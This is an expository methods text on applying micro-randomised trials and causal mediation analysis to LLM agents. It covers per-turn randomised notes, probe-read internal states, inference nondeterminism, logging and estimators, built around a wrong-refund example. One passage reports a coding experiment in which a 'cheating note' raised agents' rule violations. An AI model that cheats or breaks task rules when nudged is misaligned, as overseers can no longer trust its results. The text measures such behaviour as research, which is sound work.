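### A coin flip at every turn

In a micro-randomised trial, the researchers know the probability of every assignment. *Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes* (Qian, Yoo and colleagues, 2020) describes one such trial, BariFit, for people who had undergone weight-loss surgery. Every morning for 112 days, each participant had a 50% chance of getting a text reminder to log their food. In the agent version, the harness draws a random number at each turn, adds the note if the number is below the chosen probability, and logs the number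 and the probability.

Most experiments on agents randomise less often than every turn. Arena, a platform that ranks models by how they perform for real users, chooses an agent's main model at random once per session. This works well for comparing models, but it can't distinguish the effect of an event at turn 3 from that of the same event at turn 30. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) inserted corrective prompts into 1,200 simulated conversations of 28 turns each, but the experimental condition determined when prompts could arrive. Comparing conditions shows which schedule works better, but not the effect of any single prompt.

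Randomising every turn also lets researchers answer several questions with one set of episodes. Sawarni and colleagues ran 2,280 episodes of a customer-service benchmark and used them to estimate how much each of nine review policies would help, such as reviewing only the calls that look up an order. They then ran each policy directly for 456 episodes, 4,104 in total. The 95% intervals from the two methods overlapped for all nine policies. This is encouraging, but many of the intervals would have overlapped even with moderate errors. The estimates also relied on a model of how effects vary with the history.

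The probability of adding a note can vary from turn to turn. An experimenter interested in angry customers might add notes to their conversations more often. Suppose half the customers are angry, and the harness adds a note to 80% of their tickets but only 20% of calm customers' tickets. Without a note, the agent wrongly refunds 30% of angry customers and 10% of calm ones, and a note raises both rates by 10 percentage points. The raw rates of wrong refunds are then 36% with a note and 14% without, a difference of 22 points, because most tickets with notes come from angry customers.

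We can correct this by weighting each ticket by one over the logged probability of the assignment it received, so that angry and calm customers count equally in both groups. The rates become 30% and 20%, and the difference is the correct 10 points. This works because chance alone decides which assignment tickets with the same history receive. It would fail if an operator had sent notes to tickets that "felt tense" without recording why. Weighting also can't help at a turn where the probability was 0 or 1.

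### Turns at which no intervention is possible

At some turns the experimenter can't or shouldn't intervene. Micro-randomised trials handle this with an eligibility indicator, I_t, which is 1 if the harness may randomise at turn t and 0 otherwise. When I_t is 0, A_t is always 0. BariFit didn't need this indicator because participants could read a text message whenever it suited them, but agent experiments usually need it. In the refund example, the harness might add notes only to new customer messages, so a turn in which the agent reads a database result would be ineligible.

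Sawarni and colleagues treated every proposed tool call in the customer-service experiment as eligible for intervention, and did the same for each of the first five failed submissions in the coding experiment. When the agent proposed several calls at once in ToolSandbox, a benchmark set in a simulated phone, they treated the batch as a single intervention point.

The harness has to check that a turn is eligible before randomly assigning it a note or no note. If the experimenter later removes turns at which the agent ignored the note, the remaining turns with notes are no longer comparable to those without.

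Qian shows that the total excursion effect at a turn is the effect among eligible participants multiplied by the share who are eligible. If a note raises wrong refunds by 38 points on eligible tickets, but only 30% of tickets are eligible at turn 12, the total effect at that turn is about 11 points. It makes sense to report both effects. Episodes of different lengths fit the same scheme if every turn after an episode ends counts as ineligible.

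### Which state to record, and when

The simplest choice is a probe's readout, such as the urgency score in the refund example. A similar choice is a projection, which is the position of the activations along a fixed direction, such as the average difference between activations on urgent and calm texts. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tracked such a projection for each response in a multi-turn conversation. The readout and the projection are each a single number, and both leave out any part of "urgency" that the model represents elsewhere.

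A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers don't have to specify these features in advance, but they do have to work out what each one represents, and a feature that is zero on nearly every ticket provides little to compare. Recording the whole layer captures everything at that layer, but the direct effect may then be zero by construction. A statistical analysis would also have no matching episodes to compare, because no two tickets produce the same thousands of activation values. A whole layer is better suited to activation patching.

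The experimenter should fix the probe's layer, token position and weights before the experiment, using episodes separate from the experiment's own. Trying fifty probes and keeping the one that best predicts refunds would make the state look more important than it is.

The state must come after the intervention, which is easy to get wrong. In the tool-review experiments, the harness froze the agent's proposed call before randomising, so the activations that produced the proposal belong to the history. The first state that a review could affect is in the model's next computation. Token position also matters, because information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a state read at a token before the note can't be affected by the note.

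The measurement should also come soon after the treatment. Qian's method assumes that no intermediate confounder arises before M_t, which he considers more plausible when the measurement follows immediately. Suppose we average the urgency score over the agent's whole reply. The note may have led the agent to open with "I'll sort this out today", which raises the urgency score for the rest of the reply and also encourages the customer to demand a refund. That makes the promise an intermediate confounder. If we instead read the state at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything, the promise comes after M_t and is no longer an intermediate confounder.

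Reading the state early doesn't remove every confounder, because the note changes many other activations before that token. It also makes the effect of the state harder to separate from the effect of the text, because the prompt nearly determines the state at that point.

### Users and tools

Experiments with live users and tools give the most relevant results, but real customers would receive the wrong refunds, and nobody can repeat a conversation with the same person under other conditions. Sawarni and colleagues had a language model play the customers. This costs little money and harms no customers, but the measured effects are then for an agent dealing with simulated users, who may be more patient or easier to satisfy than real ones.

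A third option is to replay the users' and tools' replies from a log. This works until the agent does something it didn't do in the logged episode. If the note leads the agent to promise quick action but the logged conversation contains no such promise, the customer can't respond to it. Replay therefore removes the path from note to promise to demand to refund. It is suitable for measuring how a note changes the state or the next action, but not how it changes the final outcome.

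Each episode must start in a fresh simulated environment, as in *AGIBenchmark* (2026), which builds a new one for each run. If episodes shared a customer database, a refund in one could change what the agent finds in another. Statisticians call this interference, and with software agents it is easier to prevent than to model. *Estimating Time-Varying Direct and Indirect Causal Excursion Effects with Longitudinal Binary Outcomes* (Shi, Wu and Dempsey, 2022) develops methods for cases where interference occurs. Its example is a trial of phone notifications for 1,565 medical interns, in which a notification to one intern might affect colleagues.

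### The outcome score

The experimenter should also fix the scoring method before running any episodes. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) recommends rule-based scores because a language model that judges transcripts adds its own noise. In the refund example, the score could come from a lookup in the payments table at the end of the episode.

The rule also has to cover failures. Sawarni and colleagues excluded 18 of 1,236 coding episodes because the final outcome was missing, which is too few to matter much. But if a note often caused the agent to crash, excluding those episodes would hide part of the note's effect. *AGIBenchmark* records a crash of the scoring program as a fault in the task's code, so the crash doesn't count against the agent.

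Another risk is choosing among many results after seeing them. Sawarni and colleagues report effects for 49 groups of tool calls in ToolSandbox, each with a 95% interval. If review had no effect in any group, about two of these intervals would still exclude zero on average. They acknowledge the problem and suggest testing the promising groups in new trials.

### How far identical runs diverge

Two runs of the same agent on the same ticket usually differ, mainly because the software draws each token at random. A fixed random seed makes the draws repeatable. The temperature setting controls how random the draws are, and at 0 the software always chooses the most probable token. The outputs of hosted models still vary under these settings.

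Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. Computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions matters. For example, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, but subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. Since the batch size depends on how busy the server is, the same prompt can produce slightly different probabilities at different times. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) observed such fluctuations over two weeks in OpenAI's GPT-4.1, using only the letter "x" as the prompt. It notes that a service may also send successive requests to different processors.

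These differences are small, but they can affect decisions. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that they are negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. If an agent were about equally likely to grant or refuse a refund, the tokens that decide it would be in that middle range. Once one token differs, the model generates every later token from a different text.

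In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much results vary between runs, using 60,000 episodes of coding agents. At temperature 0, one agent's success rate on the same 500 tasks ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% over ten runs. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. Temperature 0 can also reduce performance. Another agent solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 but 20.4% at temperature 0. Lowering the temperature to reduce noise may therefore change the behaviour the experimenter wants to study.

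Recording activations requires access to the model's internals, so most mediation experiments will use a model on the experimenter's own server. The two agents just described also ran on the researchers' own servers, so this alone doesn't guarantee exact replay. But it lets the experimenter use software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, such as the deterministic mode described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Shah found that a local model processing one request at a time with a fixed seed replayed exactly.

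Divergence doesn't bias a randomised comparison, because the server's workload has nothing to do with the coin flips. It matters more when a researcher runs one ticket with and without a note and attributes the whole difference to the note. Every experiment should therefore include a test in which nothing changes. The experimenter takes a sample of logged prompts, runs each several times with the same settings, and reports

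- the share of repeats with the same next action,
- the share with the same final score,
- the position of the first token that differs, and
- the spread of M_t between repeats, next to the note's effect on M_t.

Actions and scores need separate match rates across repeated runs. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) ran clinical agents five times on each case and found 38 cases where the agent's orders differed between runs but the verdict did not. In 36 of these, the agent failed all five times, so runs with the same score had made different mistakes.

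### How many episodes

For the total effect of a note at one turn, a standard approximation gives the number of episodes needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size δ at the usual 5% significance level:

n ≈ 7.84 × σ² / (p(1 − p)δ²)

p is the probability of a note and σ² is the variance of the score, which is at most 0.25 for a yes-or-no outcome. With p = 0.5 and σ² = 0.25, detecting a 10-point effect takes about 780 episodes, and a 5-point effect about 3,140. If only 10% of turns get a note, because notes are rare in deployment, detecting the 5-point effect takes about 8,700 episodes. Indirect effects are often smaller than the total effect and harder to estimate, so these figures are best treated as minimums.

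The formula counts only episodes eligible at a given turn. In the coding experiment, the cheating note raised rule violations by 3.3 points after the first failed attempt (95% interval 0.6 to 6.1) and by 9.4 points after the fifth (2.9 to 15.9). The second interval is more than twice as wide, partly because fewer episodes reached a fifth failed attempt.

Averaging an effect over turns makes the estimate more precise, but the turns in an episode are not independent observations. A hundred episodes of 40 turns each contain 4,000 coin flips but only 100 outcomes. An analyst who treats each turn as a separate observation will greatly overstate the precision of the average score under each condition. The error is smaller for the difference between conditions, because the coin flips are independent, but it doesn't disappear if the notes have effects. Sawarni and colleagues cluster by episode, which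 means they add up each episode's contributions and then measure how much the totals vary between episodes. Shi and colleagues add a small-sample correction when there are fewer than 50 independent units.

Episodes that share a task may also be alike. The 2,280 customer-service episodes came from 228 tasks, each run ten times, and the published intervals treat all the episodes as independent. This is reasonable for conclusions about those 228 tasks, but clustering by task would be safer for conclusions about new ones. If the contributions of two runs of the same task have a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as large, and 2,280 episodes give about as much precision as 1,200 independent ones. For the same number of episodes, running more tasks fewer times each is therefore usually better.

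### What the log must contain

- The versions of the model, harness, tools and probe, with all sampling settings and seeds.
- The exact prompt for every model call, as tokens, because a harness may shorten or rewrite the transcript.
- Whether the turn was eligible, and why.
- The probability of intervention, the random draw, the assignment, and what the agent actually received.
- The recorded state, with its layer and token position.
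- The model's unedited output, including any reasoning that the user doesn't see.
- Every user message and tool result, in order.
- The final score, the scoring rule, and the reason the episode ended.

Two recent benchmarks show how to enforce such a list. *AGIBenchmark* checks the versions of its code and models before the first episode and does not start if anything has changed. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), a study of how models randomise in simple games, archives its prompts, original responses and random draws. A separate program replays every draw and checks that each recorded action matches the model's final reply.

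## What randomising each turn identifies and what it leaves unidentified

Randomising a note with a coin flip at each eligible turn is enough to estimate its total effect. But the urgency state isn't randomised, so splitting that effect into a part that goes through the state and a part that doesn't requires further assumptions, which more episodes can't replace. Statisticians say that data identify an effect if, given the assumptions, an unlimited number of episodes would leave only one possible value for it.

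Suppose half the customers are angry, nobody records which, and the urgency state has no influence on refunds at all.

| Customer | Note | Share of tickets with a high state | Share of wrong refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | No | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Calm | Yes | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Angry | No | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Angry | Yes | 0.90 | 0.80 |

A randomised comparison correctly estimates that the note raises the wrong-refund rate from 0.30 to 0.50. But among tickets with a note, the rate is about 0.54 in the high state and 0.35 in the low state, because more of the high-state tickets come from angry customers. Weighting these rates by how often each state occurs without a note gives θ^{10} = 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.54, or about 0.39. The total indirect effect then appears to be 0.50 − 0.39 = 0.11, more than half of the note's effect, even though the state has no effect on the wrong-refund rate.

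### Four assumptions

For an eligible turn t, Y(a, m) and M_t(b) keep their earlier meanings, and every other turn runs as usual. Qian makes four assumptions to identify excursion effects. The table splits the second and the fourth in two because an experimenter can defend one part of each better than the other.

| Assumption | In symbols | Status when the experimenter randomises notes |
|---|---|---|
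| Consistency without interference | M_t = M_t(a) if A_t = a; Y = Y(a, m) if also M_t = m; one episode's notes don't affect another episode | Separate environments and fixed software versions make it reasonable |
| Positivity for the intervention | P(A_t = 1 given H_t) lies strictly between 0 and 1 | Holds by design |
| Positivity for the state | P(M_t = m given H_t and A_t = a) > 0 for every m and a | The recorded data can show violations |
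| Sequential ignorability of A_t | A_t is independent of all potential states and outcomes given H_t | Holds by design |
| Sequential ignorability of M_t, same condition | M_t(a) is independent of Y(a, m) given H_t and A_t | Testable only by also setting the state |
| Sequential ignorability of M_t, across conditions | M_t(b) is independent of Y(a, m) given H_t and A_t, for a ≠ b | No experiment that sets only notes and states can test it |

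Positivity for the state matters because the analysis combines states from one condition with refund rates from the other. If a note always puts the model in the high state on a certain kind of ticket, no episode shows how the agent would treat such a ticket with a note and a low state. This is likely if H_t contains the complete prompt, because the prompt nearly determines the state. A coarser summary of the history restores some variation but may leave out something that affects both the state and the refund, such as the customer's anger.

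Part of the assumption about M_t is testable for agents, because an experimenter can set a model's internal state. Qian calls the whole assumption untestable, which is right for a step count, since nobody can simply set one.

### Deriving the mediation formula

The target is θ_t^{ab} = E[Y(a, M_t(b))]. The first step only rearranges the average. We average within each history, and within that over the possible values of the state:

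θ_t^{ab} = E[ Σ_m E[Y(a, m) | H_t, M_t(b) = m] × P(M_t(b) = m | H_t) ]

The second factor concerns the state alone, so randomising the notes is enough to estimate it:

1. P(M_t(b) = m | H_t) = P(M_t(b) = m | H_t, A_t = b), by sequential ignorability of A_t.
2. This equals P(M_t = m | H_t, A_t = b), by consistency.

The first factor takes four steps:

1. E[Y(a, m) | H_t, M_t(b) = m] = E[Y(a, m) | H_t, A_t = a, M_t(b) = m], by sequential ignorability of A_t.
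2. This equals E[Y(a, m) | H_t, A_t = a], by sequential ignorability of M_t across conditions.
3. This equals E[Y(a, m) | H_t, A_t = a, M_t(a) = m], by sequential ignorability of M_t within the same condition.
4. This equals E[Y | H_t, A_t = a, M_t = m], by consistency.

Positivity guarantees that the groups in these averages exist. Putting the two factors back together gives the mediation formula:

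θ_t^{ab} = E[ E{ E(Y | H_t, A_t = a, M_t) | H_t, A_t = b } ]

The formula takes the average score for each history and state under note a, averages it over the states that occur at that history under note b, and then averages over histories. If a = b, it reduces to E[E(Y | H_t, A_t = a)], which doesn't involve the state, so the total effect requires no assumption about M_t.

Step 3 fails in the example with angry customers because, among tickets with a note, those in the high state are more likely to end in a refund for reasons unrelated to the state. Recording anger as part of H_t would solve this, and the formula would correctly give a total indirect effect of zero. Step 2 relies on the stranger assumption that, once we know the history, knowing what the state would have been without a note wouldn't help us predict how the agent would treat the ticket with a note and a given state.

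### Common causes that act in different conditions

Step 2 can fail even when every comparison within a condition is fair. Suppose half the customers mention a deadline, which nobody records. Without a note, the urgency state is high exactly when the customer mentions a deadline, and the agent never issues a wrong refund. With a note, the state is high on a random half of tickets, regardless of the deadline. The agent then issues a refund only if the state is high and the customer mentioned a deadline.

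With a note, the refund rate is 0.5 in the high state and 0 in the low state. Without a note, half of tickets have a high state, so the mediation formula gives θ^{10} = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25. The true value is 0.5, because each ticket that mentions a deadline would keep its high state and get a refund. The actual refund rate with notes is 0.25, so the true total indirect effect is −0.25, but the formula gives 0.

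Deadlines affect the state only when there is no note, and the refund only when there is one. An experiment that set both the note and the state would therefore produce the same refund rates as the ordinary episodes and show no sign of a common cause.

*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2021) constructs a more realistic example in response to claims that such situations are hard to imagine. Ivermectin, a drug for river blindness, occasionally provokes an immune reaction that damages the eyes. Inside a trial, researchers assign the drug at random, and participants can visit a clinic that treats the reaction. Outside the trial, people decide for themselves whether to take the drug, and there is no clinic. Willingness to accept medical care therefore affects whether people take the drug only when they are outside the trial, and it affects their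 eyesight through the clinic only when they are inside it. The mediation formula gives the wrong answer when it is used to analyse the effect of being in the trial with the drug as the mediator.

Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, examined how large such errors might be by simulating a similar problem for knee surgery, with walking speed as the mediator and quality of life as the outcome. A hypothetical gene slows people who have no surgery and causes scarring in those who do. For a yes-or-no outcome and settings they considered plausible, the formula was wrong by at most 0.04, but this could be a large share of the effect. In one of the worst cases, the true natural direct effect was −0.055 and the formula gave −0.017, an error of almost 70%. For a continuous outcome, errors reached about three residual standard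 deviations.

Two standard causal models differ on whether they assume independence across conditions. Pearl's structural equations imply it, because they assume that the unrecorded influences on the mediator are independent of those on the outcome. Robins's weaker model restricts only what happens within a single condition. The same graph can represent both models, with arrows from A to M, from M to Y and from A to Y, but the data identify the natural effects under Pearl's model and give only a range under Robins's. An analyst who claims that the graph is correct therefore also has to say which model it represents.

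### The recanting witness

With a second turn, the natural effects of the whole sequence encounter another obstacle, and this one remains even if the experimenter records everything. Let only the first note vary, and let D be 1 if the customer demands the money back today. The note can provoke the demand through activations other than the urgency state. Two of its routes to the refund are

- A_1 → D → Y, where the demand leads to a refund without changing a recorded state, and
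- A_1 → D → M_2 → Y, where the demand raises the second urgency state, which leads to a refund.

The first route belongs to the direct effect and the second to the indirect effect. This makes the demand a "recanting witness", a term taken from a witness who withdraws an earlier statement, because θ^{10} depends on the demand's value with the note on the first route and its value without the note on the second. Steen and Vansteelandt show that calculating θ^{10} requires the joint distribution of D(1) and D(0), the demands the same customer would make with and without the note. Randomised data show only the separate distributions of D(1) and D(0).

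Suppose 60% of customers make the demand with the note and 40% make it without the note. M_2 is high exactly when there is a demand, and the agent issues a refund only when there is both a demand and a high state. Then θ^{11} = 0.6 and θ^{00} = 0.4. The missing quantity, θ^{10}, is the share of customers who would make the demand either way. If the note causes some demands and never prevents one, this share is 0.4. If the note causes some customers to make the demand and stops others from making it, the share could be as low as 0. The randomised data would be the same in both cases, so the total indirect effect could be anything from 0.2 to 0.6, even though we know how every step works.

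An assumption about individual customers, for example that the note never placates anyone, can identify what randomisation leaves unidentified. Andrews and Didelez list some assumptions of this kind for continuous variables. One is that all relationships are linear, so that the note shifts the confounder by the same amount in every episode. Another is that the note does not change how episodes rank on the confounder, though they knew of no practical application of this assumption.

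The demand causes no such conflict for the excursion effect of turn 1 through M_1. The indirect part consists of the routes that begin A_1 → M_1, and the direct part consists of all the others, including both routes above. We obtain θ_1^{10} by keeping the note, setting M_1 to the value it would have without the note, and letting the customer react. The customer either makes the demand or doesn't, and that one choice affects both M_2 and Y. Qian notes that variables affecting both later states and the outcome are common and cause no problem here, and that M_t is often one of them.

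The conflict returns if the note changes something before M_t that affects both M_t and the outcome. Early measurement makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Randomising the state as well

The trouble comes from not randomising the state M_t, so the harness should randomise it too, but only in some episodes. Miles points out that if the experimenter sets the state in every episode, the notes no longer affect it, and we can't estimate from the data how much they normally would. The harness should first choose at random whether to leave the state alone and, if not, set it to high or low at random. It should randomise the note in every episode.

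The episodes in which the harness sets the state identify E[Y(a, m)] for all four combinations of note and state, even if there are hidden common causes. They also allow the test of step 3 that Robins and colleagues describe, which compares episodes in which the harness set the state to high or low with those in which it reached the same value by itself. In the example with angry customers, the refund rate with a note is 0.50 whether the harness sets the state to high or low. In the episodes with an unaltered state, it was 0.54 when the state was high and 0.35 when it was low. This discrepancy reveals the common cause, although a discrepancy could also arise if the edit puts the model into a condition that never occurs naturally.

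This design identifies several effects without assuming that the note and the state don't interact:

- the note's effect with the state held low or held high, which are the controlled direct effects,
- the average effect of the state with and without a note, and
- interventional effects, by weighting E[Y(a, m)] by the frequencies of the states in the episodes that the harness left alone.

Randomising each turn does not identify the natural effects. If we also assumed that the note changes each ticket's outcome by the same amount in both states, the natural direct effect would be the average of that change. The experiment can refute this assumption but can't confirm it. In the first refund example, the note adds 0.10 on average in the low state and 0.30 in the high state, so the assumption is false there. If the two averages had been equal, the note's effect on individual tickets could still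 have differed between states in ways that cancelled out.

Without such an assumption, we can calculate bounds on θ^{10}, which give the range of values that fit the data. In the refund example, 80% of tickets have a low state without a note, and 20% end in a wrong refund with a note and the state held low. We can't tell from the experiment how far these two groups overlap, but the overlap must be between 0 and 20% of all tickets. The other 20% of tickets have a high state without a note, and 60% of all tickets end in a wrong refund with a note and the state held high, so this overlap is also between 0 and 20%. θ^{10} is the sum of the two overlaps, so it lies between 0 and 0.40.

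| Effect | With cross-world independence | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Total indirect effect, θ^{11} − θ^{10} | 0.24 | 0.12 to 0.52 |
| Pure direct effect, θ^{10} − θ^{00} | 0.14 | −0.14 to 0.26 |
| Pure indirect effect, θ^{01} − θ^{00} | 0.12 | −0.04 to 0.26 |

Even without the assumption, we can say that reverting the state would prevent at least 12 wrong refunds per hundred tickets with a note, but we can't say whether the note has any effect by other routes. Andrews and Didelez recommend reporting such bounds because their width shows how much a conclusion depends on the untestable assumption. Conclusions often depend on it almost entirely. In the knee-surgery case with the 70% error, for example, the bounds on the natural direct effect ran from −0.42 to 0.57.

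### Changing the question or the treatment

Interventional effects avoid cross-world assumptions by drawing the state at random. Miles shows that the formula doesn't change at a single turn with no intermediate confounder. In the refund example, 0.24 is the interventional indirect effect if the state and the refund have no hidden common cause. It is also the total indirect effect if cross-world independence holds as well. An analyst who doubts cross-world independence can still report 0.24, but must describe it as the result of reassigning states among tickets, not as the effect the state transmits.

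Interventional effects also help when episodes have different lengths. Bhandari, Daniels and Siddique (2026), in *Causal mediation analysis for longitudinal and survival data in continuous time*, study how blood-pressure medication affects deaths from cardiovascular disease in 2,552 people with high blood pressure. A patient who would live to 70 with the medication but would die at 60 without it has no untreated blood pressure at 65 to use in the comparison. Bhandari and colleagues choose interventional effects because of this problem and the recanting witness.

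Separable effects replace the single treatment with two components that could be assigned separately. Robins and colleagues develop the idea from a smoking example in which they suppose that nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and that the other substances in cigarettes cause them only in other ways. A trial of quitting contains people exposed to both components and people exposed to neither. The mediation formula then predicts the heart-attack rate for nicotine-free cigarettes. This prediction doesn't require imagining a smoker with a non-smoker's blood pressure, and a trial can check it once such cigarettes exist.

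An urgent note might combine alarming wording with the information that the manager wants the ticket closed by five o'clock. Let N be the wording and O the information, and suppose the wording affects refunds only through the urgency state and the information only by other routes. If the state and the refund also have no hidden common cause, then

E[Y(N = 0, O = 1)] = Σ_m E[Y | A = 1, M = m] × P(M = m | A = 0)

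This is the formula for θ^{10}, so it predicts 28% wrong refunds for a calmly worded note about the five o'clock deadline. The experimenter can test this prediction by writing that note, running the episodes and counting the wrong refunds. Robins and colleagues also give two conditions to check when all four versions of the note are available. The distribution of the state must not depend on O, and the distribution of the outcome for a given state must not depend on N.

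Splitting the treatment into two components seems the best option for messages and tool results, since they are easy to rewrite. Once the experimenter has run all four versions, the effects of the two components no longer depend on the formula. However, these are effects of wording and information, and they describe the urgency state only if the split is clean. It may not be, since a five o'clock deadline is itself rather urgent. A steering vector would be harder to split meaningfully.

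Steen and Vansteelandt describe another option, which applies when a recorded variable L carries the treatment's whole effect on the mediator M and influences the outcome Y only through M. The analyst can then use L in place of M, even if M and Y have a hidden common cause, provided that the cause doesn't affect L. These conditions are hard to meet in a transformer, because information can bypass almost any activation a researcher might choose as L.

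Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, keep the natural effects but express them without combining incompatible conditions. They introduce a susceptibility marker, S, a yes-or-no property that exists before the treatment and doesn't respond to it. In a vaccine trial with infection as the mediator, S would be 1 for people whose exposure and lack of immunity would lead to infection. Two conditions must hold. People with S = 0 never become infected, vaccinated or not, and people with S = 1 always become infected if unvaccinated. S then equals M(0), and

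θ^{10} = P(S = 1) × E[Y(1, 1) | S = 1] + P(S = 0) × E[Y(1, 0) | S = 0]

Each term is an average that a trial could estimate by setting the treatment and the mediator among people with a known marker. But the result holds only if the marker predicts infection perfectly and the vaccine never causes an infection. Nabi and Benkeser don't claim that these conditions are plausible in most settings. Their result is more useful for showing what one would have to know about each person than for analysing ordinary trials.

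### The dispute over cross-world assumptions

Critics object to natural effects because the assumption behind them can't be tested, even in principle, with data on the treatment, mediator and outcome, and because no well-defined intervention on a person produces Y(1, M(0)). Robins and colleagues add that the examples Pearl uses to show why natural effects matter describe something else. For instance, a nicotine-free cigarette is an intervention on a component of smoking, not on the smoker's blood pressure.

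The best argument for natural effects is that they answer the question people ask. Pearl quotes a US court, for which the question in employment discrimination is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". If qualifications are the mediator, this question is about a natural direct effect. Miles argues that people widely understand mediation to mean that the treatment changes the mediator and that this change alters the outcome. Natural indirect effects fit this meaning, but interventional ones do not always, as the supervisor example shows. Andrews and Didelez accept the critics' points but still think causal pathways are worth studying if researchers defend the assumption with knowledge of the particular case.

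Both sides have a point, and every alternative has drawbacks. Interventional and separable effects are relevant to different questions, and bounds may be too wide to be useful. In medicine, the critics' case seems stronger because researchers can do little to check the assumption. Robins and Greenland noted that a check would require a crossover trial without carryover. Researchers would have to observe a person under one condition, restore everything to how it was, and observe the same person under the other, which is rarely possible with people.

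With a language model, it is much easier to check whether M_t(0), the state without the note, predicts refunds among tickets with the same note and the same actual state. If the probe reads the state before the agent starts writing, rerunning the prompt without the note gives M_t(0), even for episodes that received a note. In the example with unrecorded deadlines, M_t(0) would predict these refunds perfectly. Among tickets with a note and a high state, the agent would refund every ticket whose state would have been high without the note and none of the others.

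This check works less well for a state averaged over the agent's reply. The reply depends on random draws, so a second run gives only one of the many values M_t(0) could have taken.

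## Estimating the effects from recorded episodes

So far, the refund rates in the example have been given. In a real experiment, the analyst has to estimate them from a limited number of episodes, usually by fitting statistical models. Even if the identification assumptions hold, the estimates can be wrong because of chance or because a model fits badly.

Suppose the experimenter runs 1,000 episodes, uses a coin flip to decide which ones get a note, and adds the note to half of them. Suppose also that the counts happen to match the earlier table exactly.

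| Note (A) | Urgency state (M) | Episodes | Wrong refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | low | 400 | 40 |
| 0 | high | 100 | 30 |
| 1 | low | 100 | 20 |
| 1 | high | 400 | 240 |

θ^{11} and θ^{00} are just the refund rates of the two groups, 260/500 = 0.52 and 70/500 = 0.14. The hard one is θ^{10}, the refund rate with a note when each ticket keeps the state it would have had without one.

### Plugging models into the formula

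The plug-in estimator replaces each part of the mediation formula with a fitted model. One model uses an episode's history and state to predict its score when there is a note. Another predicts how often each state occurs without a note. With only two states and no history to adjust for, the fitted models are the shares in the table, and the estimate is again 0.28.

The analyst can also avoid modeling the state. They fit the first model to the episodes with notes, apply it to the 500 episodes without notes using their actual states, and average the predictions. The model predicts 0.20 for the 400 low-state episodes and 0.60 for the 100 high-state ones, which again averages to 0.28. This version is more convenient when the state is more complicated than "high" or "low".

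Both versions rely heavily on the outcome model where it has little data, because most episodes with a note are in the high state but most of the predictions are for the low state.

### Weighting by hand

Weighting requires no model of the outcome. The analyst takes the episodes with notes and reweights them until their states have the distribution seen without notes. Qian proves that, under the identification assumptions,

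θ_t^{10} = E[ 1(A_t = 1) / P(A_t = 0 | H_t) × P(A_t = 0 | H_t, M_t) / P(A_t = 1 | H_t, M_t) × Y ]

where 1(A_t = 1) is 1 if the episode got a note at turn t and 0 otherwise. The second fraction is large when an episode with a note has a state more typical of episodes without one.

In the example, 500 episodes have a high state, and 400 of them got a note. Someone who knew only that the state was high would therefore put the probability of a note at 0.8. For a low state, it is 0.2. The weights are

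- high state with a note: (1/0.5) × (0.2/0.8) = 0.5
- low state with a note: (1/0.5) × (0.8/0.2) = 8

The 240 refunds in the high state contribute 240 × 0.5/1,000 = 0.12, and the 20 in the low state contribute 20 × 8/1,000 = 0.16. The total is 0.28, as before.

So the 20 refunds in the low state count for more than the 240 in the high state. Five more refunds by chance in the low state would have raised the estimate by 0.04, compared with only 0.0025 for five more in the high state. The effective sample size, a standard summary of this problem, is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For the 500 episodes with notes, it is 1,000²/6,500, or about 154.

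The plug-in estimate is no more precise in this example, because it multiplies the refund rate of the same 100 episodes by 0.8. *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* (Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser, 2012) shows that the two methods give identical answers when the history and state take only a few values and the analyst uses the raw shares. The weight of 8 makes the shortage of low-state episodes easy to see. When the analyst fits simplified models instead, the methods give different answers, and the plug-in estimate can look precise because its model extrapolates from the high state to the low one.

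A note with a stronger effect on the state makes the problem worse. If notes put 98% of tickets in the high state, only 10 episodes with notes would have a low state, and each would get a weight of 80.

### Combining the two

The multiply robust estimator starts with the plug-in prediction and uses the weights to correct its errors. In Qian's version, each episode contributes

φ_t^{10} = [1(A_t = 1)/p_t(0)] × [q_t(0)/q_t(1)] × (Y − μ_t) + [1(A_t = 0)/p_t(0)] × (μ_t − ν_t) + ν_t

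and the estimate of θ_t^{10} is the average of these contributions. For the two ordinary means, with a = 0 or 1, the contribution is

φ_t^{aa} = [1(A_t = a)/p_t(a)] × (Y − η_t(a)) + η_t(a)

The formulas use five fitted models.

| Model | What it predicts | From what |
|---|---|---|
| p_t(a) | Whether the harness adds a note at turn t | The history |
| q_t(a) | Whether the harness added a note at turn t | The history and the state |
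| μ_t | The final score if there is a note | The history and the state |
| η_t(a) | The final score with a note (a = 1) or without one (a = 0) | The history |
| ν_t | The value of μ_t in an episode without a note | The history |

The model q_t is unusual because it predicts a cause from its effect. Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser instead modelled how likely each state is with and without the treatment. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of those likelihoods can be computed from q_t and p_t. But q_t only has to predict a yes or no, which is much easier than modelling the joint distribution of a state with many dimensions. *Nonparametric efficient estimation of the longitudinal front-door functional* (2025) gives the same reason for avoiding such distributions in a related method.

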